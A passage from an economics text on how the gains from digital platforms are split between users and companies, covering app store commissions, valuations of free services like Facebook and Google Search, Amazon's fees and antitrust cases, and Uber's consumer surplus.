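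Kawaguchi, Kuroda and Sato (2021), in *Merger Analysis in the App Economy*, used a model of apps that earn money from both prices and ads to estimate the app store commission that would be best for society. For one group of apps, it was 12 to 15 percent. Cutting the rate from 30 percent to that level would raise total surplus by 2.4 percent and developers' profits by 44 percent, so its main effect would be to move money from the store to developers. For the other apps, total surplus hardly changed as the rate varied around 30 percent.

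Actual prices fit this pattern. In 2025 YouTube Premium, which has to pay for music and videos, cost $13.99 a month on the web and $18.99 through Apple. At a 30 percent commission, Apple takes $5.70 of the $18.99. The subscriber paid $5.00 of that through the higher price, and YouTube paid the other 70 cents. In August 2020 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, offered players $9.99 worth of game currency for $7.99 if they paid Epic directly. Extra game currency costs Epic almost nothing, so the discount was partly a tactic in its dispute with Apple, which removed the game from its store the same day.

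Epic sued Apple and Google. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided that Epic had not proved Apple to be an illegal monopolist, but ordered Apple to let developers tell users about other ways to pay. In 2024 Apple allowed links to them but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on purchases made through those links. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred any commission on these purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but said that Apple could seek some payment. Google lost its case before a jury in 2023 and lost its appeal in July 2025. That November Google and Epic proposed a settlement that would cap many of Google's fees at 9 or 20 percent.

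In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell users about cheaper offers. It imposed the fine under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms treat other businesses. In October 2025 a British tribunal ruled that Apple's commissions had been unfairly high and that developers had passed half of the excess on to users.

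Lower commissions have not reliably led to lower prices. A study that Apple commissioned from the consulting firm Analysis Group, published in November 2025, compared prices in the European Union before and after developers moved to terms with lower fees. For about nine in ten products, the price stayed the same or rose. Apple had an interest in that result, and the comparison covered only a few months on either side of the change. But the result matches the prediction for the costless case in the table, and developers who are used to charging $4.99 have little reason to lower their prices quickly.

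### Apple's margins

PC makers all bought Windows from Microsoft and had little to set them apart. Apple keeps its operating system, iOS, for its own phones, so customers who want iOS have to buy an iPhone. Users who switch to an Android phone also have to buy apps again and give up features that work only between Apple devices.

Apple's annual accounts show an operating profit of between 24 and 35 percent of revenue in every fiscal year from 2010 to 2025. In fiscal 2025 it was $133 billion on revenue of $416 billion. Services, which include the App Store, had a gross margin of about 75 percent, roughly twice that of devices. By contrast, the average innovator in Nordhaus's model loses a fifth of its advantage each year and would have less than 5 percent of it left after 15 years. But Apple kept introducing new phones, so its profits come from a series of innovations as well as from the first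 iPhone.

The evidence on users' gains is much thinner. The fall in quality-adjusted prices covers phones from all makers, and the $33.6 billion for apps covers one country on two platforms, so neither figure can be compared directly with Apple's profit. But that profit can be used to calculate how much users would need to gain for a given split. Apple said in January 2025 that customers were actively using 2.35 billion of its devices, which works out at about $57 of operating profit per device that year. If users valued each device at $57 a year more than it cost them, they got half of the combined gain to users and Apple. To get the 90 percent that Song found for processors, they would have to value it at about $510 a year more than it cost. A gain of $57 is easy to believe for something people use every day, and $510 is possible for many owners, but nobody has measured the typical owner's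 gain.

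## Search engines and social media

Google Search and Facebook earn their money from advertisers, as broadcast television did, and charge their users nothing. Without a price to go by, economists have valued these services by the time people spend on them, or by how much people would have to be paid to give them up. For Facebook alone, estimates range from about $60 to about $1,200 a year per American user. Some people who would demand money to quit a social network would also prefer that it did not exist, so it is uncertain whether users gain or lose overall.

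### Valuing the internet by the time people spend on it

In 2004 Americans spent about 0.2 percent of their budgets on internet access but around 10 percent of their leisure time online. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow built on this contrast in *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them* (2006). They valued each hour online at the user's wage, because the user gives up other uses of that time. The wage works like a price. People with higher wages give up more for each hour online, so the way time online varies with wages shows how strongly demand responds to that price.

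Suppose someone is awake 112 hours a week and could earn $20 an hour. Valuing every waking hour at that wage gives a "full income" of about $116,500 a year. Seven hours a week online account for $7,280 of that, or 6 percent. If a 10 percent higher wage would cut that time by 15 percent, a straight demand line gives a surplus of $7,280 ÷ (2 × 1.5), or about $2,400. If demand responded that strongly at every price, the surplus would be $7,280 ÷ (1.5 − 1), or about $14,600. The estimate depends on the choice of demand curve as much as it did for electricity and the PC.

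Goolsbee and Klenow estimated the gain from the internet at about 2 percent of full income, or several thousand dollars per user. That is roughly ten times what a quick calculation from spending on internet access would give.

Wages are a doubtful measure of what many people's time is worth. Someone who is retired, or who can't get extra hours at work, may give up little by spending an evening online. Time spent is also a poor guide to how much more one user gains than another. *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) sorted Facebook users into three groups by time spent on the site. The most active group spent almost 13 times as long there as the least active, but wanted only about twice as much money to give it up for a month ($40.61 against $19.72).

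The method doesn't work at all for search engines, because a better search engine takes less time to use. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist at the time, counted the time saved instead. He used an experiment in which people needed about 22 minutes to answer a question in a library and 7 minutes online. After allowing for how seldom people look up such questions, he estimated that search saved nearly four minutes per day, worth about $500 a year at the average wage. His estimate is among the lowest, even though he had an interest in a high one.

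### Asking people to give a service up

In their choice experiments, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each person to choose once between keeping a service and giving it up for a year in return for a stated sum. They varied the sum from person to person, and the median valuation is the sum at which half the respondents would keep the service. They surveyed a representative sample of American internet users through Google Surveys in the summers of 2016 and 2017 and collected 64,940 answers.

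| Give up every service of this kind for a year | Median, 2016 | Median, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 |
| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 |
| Maps | $2,693 | $3,648 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $634 | $842 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 |
| Music | $140 | $168 |
| Messaging | $135 | $155 |

These choices were hypothetical, and the highest figures are hard to believe. The 2017 median for search, $17,530, is more than a quarter of that year's median American household income. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that many people need search and email for their jobs. If so, part of that figure is the value of search as a work tool, and some of that value goes to employers.

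Another exercise in the same study gave much lower values. People saw short lists that mixed services with pay cuts and picked the best and worst item on each. On average, they ranked losing all search engines for a year as less bad than earning $1,000 less, and losing the entire internet as less bad than earning $5,000 less. By contrast, the eight medians in the table add up to about $32,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the two methods, but that shows only that both rank the services similarly. They also note that the sum of the medians is close to an estimate derived from the prices of phones and computers and the data people use. They trust the changes from year to year more than the levels, though for search the margins of error in the two years overlap.

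Users got most of the gain from search even at the low valuation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $52 billion in the United States in 2017 from all its businesses, or roughly $180 per American internet user. The ranking exercise valued search at $500 to $1,000 a year. If all of Alphabet's American revenue had been profit from search, users would still have kept 74 to 85 percent of the combined gain. At the $17,530 valuation, they would have kept 99 percent.

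The researchers offered a representative sample of American Facebook users real payments of between $1 and $1,000 to leave Facebook for a month. They told participants that they would carry out the choice of one person in every 200, and pay only after checking that the person had stayed away. The median user wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, a drop that could be due to chance. People wanted 4.5 times as much for a month away as for a week. Those who also used Instagram or YouTube wanted less, which suggests that these services partly replace Facebook.

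The team then ran real-money tests with students in a European laboratory. The median student wanted €536 to give up the messaging service WhatsApp for a month, €97 for Facebook and €59 for digital maps, but €6.79 for Instagram and nothing for Twitter. The students said they relied on WhatsApp to organize their lives with family, friends and classmates. Respondents to the American survey had valued all messaging services together at $155 for a whole year. Part of the difference reflects how little Americans used WhatsApp, but it also shows how much a service's value to a person depends on which services their friends use.

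### Who gains, by income and country

*The Digital Welfare of Nations* extended the method to 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries. Facebook invited them at the top of their feeds and offered each the equivalent of $5 to $100 to stop using the service for a month. Each choice had a 2 percent chance of being carried out, and 113 people received a total of about $14,400. Eighty-one percent refused $5, and 24 percent refused $100. The median value users placed on a month of Facebook was $31, with country medians ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

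The researchers valued nine other services, including Google Search, YouTube and WhatsApp, by having users pick the best and worst items from short lists, with no money at stake, and scaling the results to the Facebook figure. The total estimated value of the ten services was $2.52 trillion a year across the 13 countries, about 6 percent of their combined GDP. The United States accounted for $1.29 trillion.

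Within countries, people in poor neighborhoods wanted about as much money to leave Facebook as people in rich ones. An equal dollar gain is a larger share of a small income, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that free services reduce inequality. The opposite happened with the Pentium M laptop processor. The researchers inferred wealth from Facebook's estimate of where each user lived, which gave the right zip code for only about 68 percent of American users. Such errors make rich and poor look more alike than they are. But the researchers also asked users directly about their education, and those with and without college degrees gave similar valuations.

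The pattern across countries is less certain. For each additional $10,000 of GDP per person, the value people placed on the ten services was about 2 percentage points lower as a share of GDP per person. That estimate weights countries by their number of Facebook users, so the United States dominates it. Weighting all 13 countries equally halves the effect and makes it statistically weak. For Facebook alone, the median valuation was about 1 percent of GDP per person in both Norway and Romania.

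The researchers compared the value of Facebook to its users in the 13 countries with the worldwide advertising revenue of its owner, Meta, which was $115 billion. They put the users' value at $246 billion in one passage and $284 billion in another, or 2.1 to 2.5 times the revenue. The true ratio would be higher, since Meta's revenue also came from other countries and from Instagram. However, the researchers calculated the total by multiplying the number of users by the median valuation instead of the mean. Four of the eight researchers worked for Meta, and another had done so during the study.

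All of these figures measure willingness to accept (WTA).

### Five dollars or ninety-nine

Facebook looks far less valuable when people are asked what they would pay for it than when they are asked what they would accept to give it up. After a pilot survey, Sunstein put both questions to a national sample of 828 Americans. The median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use it but wanted $99 to stop. The mean amount users would pay was higher, at $17.58, because a minority would pay a lot.

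The WTA answers look suspiciously uniform. The median was $99 or $100 for eight of the nine platforms in the survey, including both WhatsApp and the job network LinkedIn, and $88 for YouTube. The European students, with real money at stake, had valued WhatsApp at about 350 times as much as LinkedIn. Many of Sunstein's respondents probably named a round sum that sounded fair. In *Valuing Facebook* (2019), he argued that such answers, like refusals to pay, may be a form of protest. He also suggested that social media may be "Wasting Time Goods", which people use without thinking them worth paying for.

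According to its accounts, Facebook's 2018 revenue was about $112 for each monthly user in the United States and Canada. Its operating margin was 45 percent, so its operating profit was about $50 per user there if the margin was the same everywhere.

| Value to an American Facebook user | Dollars a year | Users' share, with profit of $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Most they would pay, median (survey) | 60 | 55% |
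| Most they would pay, mean (survey) | 211 | 81% |
| Least they would accept, median (real payments, 2017) | 453 | 90% |
| Least they would accept, median (survey) | 1,188 | 96% |

Users keep more than half of the value on every measure, but the claim that they keep nearly all of it depends on using willingness to accept (WTA). Facebook's revenue per user in the United States and Canada doubled between 2018 and 2023, to about $227, and Meta then stopped publishing the figure. In 2025 Meta made an operating profit of about $83 billion, or roughly $23 for each of the 3.6 billion people worldwide who used at least one of its apps daily.

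Estimates of the national total differ even more. A study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Valuing free goods* (2025), put Facebook's contribution to American welfare at $231 billion between 2003 and 2017, or $16 billion a year on average, although Facebook did not yet exist in 2003. *The Digital Welfare of Nations* gives $137 billion a year. The largest estimate, $31 billion a month, comes from an experiment that also measured whether participants, who wanted large payments to leave Facebook, were happier using it.

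### Paying people to leave Facebook

Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow ran a Facebook experiment in the weeks before the American elections of November 2018 (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). They recruited 2,743 people through ads on the site and asked each for the smallest payment they would take to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median was $100 and the mean $180. Of the 61 percent who would do it for less than $102, the researchers paid a random half to deactivate and compared them with the rest, who kept their accounts.

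People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They followed the news less and knew less about it, and their political opinions became less polarized. They also reported being happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed. The improvement was about 0.09 standard deviations, which the researchers put at 25 to 40 percent of the effect of therapy and similar treatments. Several weeks after the experiment ended, they were still using the Facebook app less than the others.

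Two later experiments had people deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) found that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram, compared with people who left for only the first week. Both effects are small and in the same direction as the 2018 result.

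In the 2018 experiment, the median person who had left Facebook still wanted about $86 to stay away for another four weeks, though people might have asked for little or nothing if they were happier without it. Allcott and his co-authors concluded that the usual surplus measure overstates the gains from Facebook by at most 14 percent. They estimated those gains at $31 billion a month by multiplying the mean amount people asked for, $180, by 172 million American users.

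Sunstein finds the $86 puzzling and offers several speculative explanations. People may have started from the $100 they had named a month earlier and adjusted it slightly. The improvement may have been too small for them to notice or to connect with leaving Facebook. They may value things that a happiness survey doesn't capture, such as knowing the news and keeping up with relatives, even if these make them somewhat anxious. Or they may dislike being off Facebook when others are on it, in which case the $86 reflects other people's use of Facebook more than their own enjoyment of it.

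### Products that users would rather nobody had

In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth tested this last possibility on more than 1,000 American college students. They asked three questions, each with money at stake. The first was how much users would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on. The second was how much they would need if the other participants at their university were also asked to leave. The third was what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants on campus to be off the platform together.

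| Average value to current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping it while others keep it | $55 | $47 |
| Keeping it while some others leave | $39 | $37 |
| Having it on campus at all | −$24 | −$6 |

The average TikTok user would want $55 to leave the platform if others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone to leave. About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would prefer a campus without the platform. Including students who didn't use the platforms raised the average amount students would pay to shut them down to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

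The two answers are compatible because quitting alone is different from the platform never having existed. If u is a user's gain from the platform's existence and c is the harm of staying off it while everyone else is on it, a user who quits alone gives up u and suffers c, and so demands a payment of u + c. For TikTok, u is −$24 and u + c is $55, so c is $79. The $55 therefore mainly reflects the harm of being left out. The payment a person demands equals their gain from a product only when c is zero, as it is for an ordinary product.

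The $79 is a rough figure because it mixes money people would accept with money they would pay, but the usual gap between the two can't explain why the value of having TikTok on campus is below zero. The direct questions gave mixed support. When asked whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57 percent of Instagram users said yes but only 33 percent of TikTok users did, far fewer than the 60 percent who put a negative value on having TikTok on campus. Perhaps students find a month's break with their classmates more attractive than a permanent end to TikTok. Among those who wanted a shutdown but stayed on the platform, 76 percent of Instagram users and 40 percent of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Only 5 percent of students would prefer a world without the Maps app, which people use by themselves.

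*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) finds that social media's effect on college students' welfare is positive by the standard measure but negative once the harm to people who stay off is counted. The result may be weaker for older people, or for services such as Facebook groups and YouTube, because college students are unusually heavy users who live close together. Where the result holds, it makes little sense to ask how users and the company split the gain, since the company profits and the average user loses. Willingness-to-accept (WTA) totals for social media, including the trillions in *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, may therefore reflect a good deal of fear of exclusion. This fear matters much less for search and maps, because other people's searches don't harm a person who stops using a search engine.

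The same distinction matters to regulators who want to know which apps compete. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps more when everyone lost TikTok than when they alone gave it up. Paying individuals to quit can therefore understate how well apps substitute for each other. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the US Federal Trade Commission had not proved Meta held a monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube competed with it for the same users' time.

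### What users give in return

Users of free services pay with attention, with data about themselves, and perhaps through the prices of the products in the ads.

The price someone names for giving up Facebook already reflects the time they would get back, so there is no need to subtract the value of that time. The effect of ads can be measured separately because, since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5 percent of its users from ever seeing one. About nine years later, a team of academics and Meta employees offered 53,166 users, some who saw ads and some who did not, money to stop using Facebook. The median valuation was about $32 a month, with no measurable difference between the two groups. The study was large enough to detect a difference of $3.18 a month, so ads probably reduce Facebook's value to the typical user by less than a tenth, or under $40 a year.

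Either people don't mind the ads much, or the useful ones make up for the rest. But the experiment removed only the ads. Users who saw none still had a feed designed to hold the attention of the 99.5 percent who did, and Facebook still collected their data. The comparison would miss any harm from the pursuit of attention itself, because that harm would affect both groups equally.

A change Apple made in 2021 indicates what some of the data is worth to Meta. Apple began requiring apps to ask iPhone users before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites, and many users refused. Meta expected this to reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion, or a little over $3 for each of its roughly 3 billion Facebook users. Users may value their privacy much more highly than that. *Facebook isn't free* (2020) treats data as the price of the service and asks how much a more competitive social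 network would collect if users could see what they were giving away. Its survey of Americans suggests substantial harm. But people who have never sold their data have little idea of its price, so answers about privacy have the same weakness as answers about giving up Facebook.

Meta has put its own price on the combination of ads and data. In November 2023 it began offering Europeans Facebook and Instagram without ads for €9.99 a month on the web, when it was earning about $6 a month per European Facebook user. A company that sells an ad-free version expects its heaviest users to buy it, and they are worth the most to advertisers, which would justify charging more than its average revenue per user. A year later Meta cut the monthly price to €5.99. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million for not offering a free version that used less personal data.

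The remaining cost falls on shoppers. Advertisers spent about $259 billion online in the United States in 2024, nearly $2,000 per household. If they recovered all of it through higher prices, this would cancel much of households' gain from free services when the gain is measured by what people would pay for them, but little of it when measured by what people would accept to give them up (WTA).

The true cost must be well below $2,000, because online ads partly replaced newspaper and television ads, salespeople and shop windows, which shoppers also paid for. Ads can also lower prices by helping small sellers find customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a finding that each dollar spent on Meta's ads brings advertisers more than three dollars in sales. An advertiser that keeps a third of each sale after paying for the goods roughly breaks even at that rate, and some of the sales are taken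 from rivals. Advertisers as a group may therefore gain little, and shoppers pay whatever part of the ad spending is passed on in prices.

### The Google search case

Shoppers pay more when the company selling the ads has no competition. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled, in a case brought by the US Justice Department and a group of states, that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads beside the results. Google handled almost 90 percent of American searches in 2020 and about 95 percent of those on phones.

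Mehta found that Google had raised the price of text ads without regard to what rivals charged, much as Microsoft had set the price of Windows. Users don't pay for searches, so he looked for harm to them in the quality of the results. Google had concluded in a 2020 study that it would not lose revenue if it made its search results significantly worse, which a company facing real competition could not count on.

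The illegal conduct was a set of contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and in browsers. Google paid $26.3 billion for these default positions in 2021. Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022, under an agreement that gave it 36 percent of Google's revenue from searches in Apple's Safari browser. Part of the gain from search thus goes to the companies that control access to users, rather than to users or Google. Users may get some of it back through cheaper phones and free browsers, though Apple's margins suggest that it keeps most of its share.

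In September 2025 Mehta refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome and Google's AI assistant Gemini. He also ordered Google to share part of its search index and its data on users' behavior with qualified competitors. He let Google keep paying to be the default, because a ban would have hurt phone makers and browser developers. A December order limited default agreements to one year. Google appealed in January 2026 and the government in February.

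How much users would gain from more competition in search depends on why they choose Google. Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and co-authors studied this in experiments with American desktop users in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025). When they made Google users pick a search engine from a list, the share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, 33 percent of those who accepted chose to keep using it. When they changed users' default search engine to Bing, many did not change it back.

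From these results, the researchers estimated that if users were better informed and more attentive, Bing's share would rise by 15 percentage points and each user would gain about $6 a year. That is far less than any estimate of what search is worth, which suggests that Google's users lose little by not using Bing. But the estimate covers only the search engines that existed at the time. As with Microsoft and Netscape, nobody can observe what users would have gained from rivals that the contracts kept from growing.

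## Online shopping and ride-hailing

Amazon and Uber take a cut of each sale, so their prices, fees and sales volumes give firmer evidence of what users gained than is available for search engines and social networks, which are free to use. The evidence also covers the years when both companies went from thin profits or heavy losses to large profits, so it can be used to test a popular argument that platforms treat users well at first and take the value back later.

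### What online shopping is worth to households

*Assessing the Gains from E-Commerce* (Dolfen, Einav and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much American households gained from online shopping, using credit and debit card payments that passed through the Visa network between 2007 and 2017. By 2017 these payments made up about 22 percent of all US consumption. The data include the shop, the date and the amount, but not the items or their prices, so the researchers used the cost of travel as a stand-in for price. They estimated that driving to a store cost $3.18 for each mile of distance, including the return trip and the shopper's time.

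The first gain is convenience, which means buying the same things from the same company without the trip. People who lived within a mile of a chain's store made about 7 percent of their purchases from that chain online, and people 40 to 50 miles away made about 30 percent. How readily shoppers switch to buying online as the trip gets longer shows how much they value avoiding it. Having the online option was worth about $18 on an average purchase of $77. Only about a tenth of Visa transactions were of this kind, so the gain came to at most 0.4 percent of consumption.

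Most of the benefit came from access to more shops. In 88 percent of online sales, measured by value, the card had not paid for anything in the same company's physical stores. To value this wider choice, Dolfen and colleagues used a model in which the gain is

(1/(1 − s))^((φ−1)/(φ(σ−1))) − 1.

Here s is the share of consumption spent online, which was a little under 8 percent in 2017. The elasticity σ measures how readily shoppers switch between online and physical shops when the cost of one changes, and Dolfen and colleagues estimated it at 4.3. The parameter φ measures how quickly dealing with additional shops becomes a burden. They estimated it at 1.74 from how people with larger budgets spread their spending.

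The estimated gain from online shopping is 1.06 percent of consumption, or about $1,150 per household in 2017. If shoppers switch as readily between online and physical shops as between two physical shops (a σ of 6.1), the gain falls to 0.68 percent, or about $740. Both estimates are based on how much people chose to spend online, so they can't separate the effects of lower prices, wider choice and easier access.

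| Group | Share of consumption spent online | Gain as share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Household income up to $50,000 | 3.4% | 0.45% |
| Household income above $50,000 | 9.7% | 1.32% |
| Less densely populated counties | 5.1% | 0.67% |
| More densely populated counties | 7.9% | 1.07% |

Richer households gained almost three times as much as poorer ones relative to their spending, and the gap in dollars was larger still. City dwellers gained more than people in rural areas, although rural shoppers have fewer stores nearby. These differences come entirely from the second column, because Dolfen and colleagues used the same σ and φ for everyone. They also assumed that people without cards bought nothing online, which lowers the figure for poorer households. If a rural shopper finds online shops harder to replace than a New Yorker does, the true gap between them is smaller.

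The model assumes that new shops open until none earns an extra profit, so producers cannot gain in it. Amazon's accounts help fill this gap. Its North American operating profit, which excludes cloud computing, was $2.8 billion in 2017. Industry estimates put American purchases on Amazon at about $200 billion that year, so Amazon earned about 1.4 cents per dollar of sales. Dolfen and colleagues' figures imply that shoppers gained about 14 cents for each dollar they spent online. On these numbers, shoppers received about 90 percent of the combined gain.

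By 2025 Amazon's North American profit was about $30 billion on American sales of roughly $500 billion, or 6 cents per dollar. If shoppers still gained 14 cents per dollar, their share of the combined gain had fallen to about 70 percent. The comparison is rough because the profit includes Canada, Mexico and the Whole Foods grocery chain, and nobody has updated the 14-cent estimate.

### Amazon's cut

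Independent sellers account for about 60 percent of the units sold on Amazon. They pay a selling fee and a commission on each sale, usually 8 to 15 percent. Many also pay Amazon to store, pack and deliver their goods and to advertise them in its search results. Together, these charges determine Amazon's take rate, the share of each transaction that a platform keeps. For sellers who used Amazon's delivery service, the take rate rose from 27.6 percent in 2014 to an estimated 39.5 percent in 2018, according to Publishers Weekly's *Taking a Closer Look at the FTC Lawsuit Against Amazon* (2023). By 2023 it was close to half.

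These figures come from a case that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states brought against Amazon in September 2023. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) accuses Amazon of using two practices to illegally maintain monopolies in two markets, one serving shoppers and the other serving sellers.

The first is punishing sellers for offering discounts on other sites. Amazon's software constantly checks prices across the internet. If a seller offers the same product for less elsewhere, Amazon may remove the seller from the "Buy Box", the panel with the button that adds an item to the cart, or push the product far down in the search results. Until 2019, Amazon's American contracts explicitly banned sellers from charging less on other sites. The FTC argues that these penalties have the same effect as the ban.

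The second practice is requiring sellers to use Amazon's delivery service to get the label for Prime, the paid membership that includes free fast delivery. Most products need the label to reach Amazon's best customers. The requirement makes selling on several sites at once expensive, because sellers can't easily fill all their orders from one independent warehouse.

Amazon replies that sellers choose its services because they are good value. In its published response to the lawsuit, it says its delivery fees average 30 percent less than the standard shipping of other large logistics companies and 70 percent less than comparable two-day shipping. If that is right, part of the increase in the take rate comes from sellers paying Amazon for work they used to pay someone else to do. A seller who used to spend 25 percent of revenue on storage and delivery and now pays Amazon 20 percent for them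 is better off, even though the take rate has risen.

That defense is weaker for advertising, which delivers nothing to the shopper. Amazon's advertising revenue grew from about $5 billion in 2017 to about $68 billion in 2025, twice the combined operating profit of its North American and international shopping businesses. If half of that revenue is profit, sellers' advertising accounts for all of the shopping businesses' operating profit. Advertising funded broadcast television in much the same way, except that Amazon's advertisers also set the prices in its shop.

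A second government case concerns those ads, which Amazon sells by auction. In a standard auction of this type, the winner pays roughly the second-highest bid. In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states accused Amazon of adding a hidden minimum price after the bidding had closed. If the two highest bids for a keyword were $2.00 and $1.00, the winner would expect to pay about $1.00, but a hidden minimum of $1.60 would raise the price to $1.60. TechSpot's *FTC sues Amazon over alleged $20 billion scheme* (2026) reports the allegation that this affected 70 to 80 percent of auctions in recent years. Reuters' *Amazon sued by FTC, 22 US states over ad sales practices* (2026) gives the alleged cost to advertisers as $20 billion or more, and the Maryland Attorney General's *Maryland, FTC Sue Amazon Over Secret Ad Surcharge Scheme* (2026) dates the alleged practice back more than seven years. Amazon says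 the case rests on a misunderstanding of how advertisers make decisions. An advertiser that bids according to the sales each ad brings in would lower its bids if prices rose, which would limit the damage.

### Do the fees raise shoppers' prices?

Physical goods, unlike most apps, cost money to supply, so higher fees can raise their prices. If competition leaves sellers with no extra profit, a product that costs $12 to make sells for $20 when fees take 40 percent of the price and for $24 when they take 50 percent.

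Normally, shoppers' ability to buy where prices are lower would limit Amazon's fees. A seller whose own website costs only 20 percent of revenue to run could charge $15 there. If Amazon punishes the seller for doing so, the seller may charge $20 on both sites, and $24 on both after Amazon raises its fees. Shoppers who compare prices then see no reason to leave Amazon, so it loses few sales by raising fees. By this argument, the fees also raise prices for people who never use Amazon.

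Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents* quotes an Amazon executive who expected the cost of ads to be passed on as "higher prices for customers". The FTC also accuses Amazon of raising prices directly with an algorithm called Project Nessie, which between 2015 and 2019 predicted which price increases other stores would copy. The Daily Upside's *FTC Gets Specific in Its Amazon Antitrust Case* reports the FTC's estimate that Nessie brought in more than $1 billion in extra profit, and Amazon's response that the tool was meant to stop automatic price-matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. Even if the FTC is right, $1 billion is only about $8 per American household over the whole period, though people who bought from the stores that copied Amazon also paid more.

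Other evidence suggests that online shopping has held prices down. Dolfen and colleagues cite a study by Goolsbee and Klenow that found lower inflation online than in physical stores. But the lawsuits concern whether today's online prices would be lower if sellers were free to discount, which no public study has measured.

Courts may produce better evidence. In October 2026 a federal judge partly approved a class action by shoppers who say that Amazon's pricing policies made them pay more on Walmart's and eBay's sites (Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit*). The ruling determined who may sue together but did not decide whether prices rose. The FTC's trial against Amazon was scheduled to start on March 29, 2027 (MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025), but by October 2026 the two sides were arguing about a further delay.

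### Tracing the demand for Uber rides

Cohen and colleagues measured how riders respond to a wide range of fares by comparing requests on either side of each threshold where Uber's rounded surge multiplier changed.

At one threshold, the displayed multiplier jumped from 1.2 to 1.3, which raised the fare by 8.3 percent, and requests fell by about 3 percent. Dividing 3 by 8.3 gives an elasticity of 0.36. The average elasticity across all thresholds was 0.55.

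Just above a price threshold, fewer people request a car, so those who do wait about eight seconds less. This makes the higher price seem to deter riders less than it does. Uber also rounded displayed waiting times to whole minutes, so the researchers used the jumps between minutes to measure how much riders dislike waiting. Correcting for the shorter waits made little difference.

Cohen and colleagues then used these responses to calculate consumer surplus. Suppose 100 people took a ride at the normal fare, which averaged $13.30. With an elasticity of 0.55, 89 of them would still have ridden at 1.2 times that fare, so each of those 89 saved at least $2.66, for a total of $237. At 1.3 times the fare, about 85 would still have ridden, and each of them saved another $1.33. They repeated this calculation with the response measured at each fare level, up to 4.9 times the normal fare, and assumed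 that nobody would pay more than that. They then did the same for people who had paid surge fares.

Uber riders' consumer surplus in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco totaled an estimated $2.88 billion in 2015. The national estimate is $6.76 billion, assuming that riders elsewhere gained as much per dollar spent. In the four cities, the surplus was about twice what drivers received in fares and more than six times Uber's revenue.

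Assuming that demand continued beyond the 4.9 cutoff, with the response measured at the highest fares, would raise the total by 34 percent. If riders had responded with the average elasticity of 0.55 at every step, the surplus would be more than $2 for each dollar spent. The difference between that figure and the published $1.57 is unexplained.

People who open the app during a surge may differ from those who open it at other times. For example, they may be leaving a concert or unable to find a taxi in the rain. When Cohen and colleagues matched the two groups by place, time and past use of Uber, their estimate of the surplus rose by about 10 percent. Accounting for the scarcity of alternatives during a surge lowered the estimate by 3 to 4 percent.

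Marginal Revolution's *What is the social value of Uber?* (2016) argues that the estimate is still too low because it omits option value. Knowing they could get a ride may let people go out without a car, even if they end up walking home.

The main reason Cohen and colleagues' estimate may be too high is that riders had only minutes to adjust to a surge. *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, a study of New York, accounts for riders' choice among Uber, Lyft, taxis and public transport, and finds a gain of 72 cents per dollar, less than half of that estimate. The gains were largest where and when taxis and public transport served people poorly. About 64 percent of the gains came from changing fares with demand, probably because higher fares at busy times kept cars available for the people who most wanted one.

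Drivers gain less than they are paid, since they give up time and pay for their cars. In 2019, Keith Chen and co-authors used the hours drivers chose to work at different rates of pay to estimate that about 40 percent of their earnings was surplus. If drivers got 75 cents of each dollar in fares, their surplus was about 30 cents, well below either estimate for riders.

### Who paid for the cheap rides

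Uber lost about $2 billion worldwide in 2015 on fares of roughly $10 billion, so its investors added about 20 cents to every dollar riders paid. Part of the riders' gain was therefore a transfer from investors.

Riders gained at most 20 cents per dollar from that subsidy, which is 13 percent of Cohen and colleagues' $1.57, or 28 percent of the 72 cents in the New York study. The true share for American riders was probably lower. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, said the company was losing about $1 billion a year in China and making a profit in the United States. Some of the losses also went on engineers, advertising and driver bonuses.

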